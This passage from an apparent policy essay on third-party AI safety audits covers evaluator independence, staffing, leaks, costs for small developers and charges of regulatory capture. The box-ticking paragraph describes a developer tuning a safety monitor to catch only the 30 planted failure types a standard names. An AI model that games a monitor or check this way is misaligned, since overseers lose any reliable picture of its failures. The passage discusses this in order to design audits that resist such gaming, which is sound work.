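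Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, goes further than that draft in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), which calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the leading developers and a government power to block risky training. *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations* (Chen, 2026) describes the Accenture deal as the first step in Amodei's wider plan to slow AI development. The power to block training would let the government act on an evaluator's warning, but whether the evaluator gave one would still depend on who appointed and paid them.

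None of the rules in force requires evaluators to be chosen at random, to be paid from a common fund or to have their work routinely repeated by a second evaluator. A developer could adopt some of these measures voluntarily by asking an outside body to pick its evaluator, depositing the fee in advance and giving up the right to end the contract early.

### Objections

There may be too few qualified evaluators. Six METR employees now work inside Anthropic. Placing a team of that size at each of the accord's six signatories would take 36 people, roughly the whole staff of METR by Gyges's count. Desai points out that technical testers and traditional auditors each have skills the other group lacks, so mixed teams could help. Higher fees would also attract more people in time. A requirement that takes effect before there are enough qualified people would produce weak audits with official approval.

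Developers also have good reason to fear leaks, because the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can't be undone. Brundage and colleagues argue that companies already show secrets to financial auditors, possible buyers and hired hackers. They suggest letting only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on the developer's premises, or having an AI system summarise it. The summaries need checking, because an AI system can leave out a detail the auditor needs.

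Audits are a heavier burden for small developers. A $5 million audit would take 0.01% of annual revenue from a developer that earns $50 billion and 10% from one that earns $50 million. California limits its heaviest duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Such a threshold protects small companies but exempts any that build a dangerous system, so a rule might also depend on what a model can do.

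Box-ticking is harder to prevent with a threshold or a subsidy. Developers who know what an auditor will check can prepare for those checks and neglect everything else. In the running example, a developer could tune its monitor to catch the 30 kinds of planted failure named in a standard while still missing other kinds. Auditors therefore need the freedom to invent tests and to widen the scope when they find something odd. That freedom makes their reports harder to compare, which is one reason to keep a small common set of tests as well.

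David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge is that large developers want rules that they can afford and their rivals can't. It deserves to be taken seriously because Anthropic would help to shape rules for its own competitors, and the fixed cost of compliance favours big companies. But it applies much more to some designs than to others. Rules that took the choice of evaluator away from developers would reduce their influence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms of the White House Accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord leaves more room for capture because, under its terms, the six companies meet regularly to establish the industry's safety standards themselves.

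Firms that sell audits have a financial interest in stricter rules, which would bring them more customers and fewer cheap competitors. Desai, who wants stricter rules for auditors, sells AI audits. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another auditor argues that a credible market protects those who do the work properly from "being undercut by those who don't". The accounting firm EY, which also sells audits, has published advice for boards on the accord, *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* by Smith, Link and colleagues (2026). The argument about undercutting may still be right, since Gujarat's plants were paying less for audits than the measurements cost. But rules written mainly by audit firms could favour the credentials and paperwork they already sell over finding out whether anyone would notice the deleted backups.
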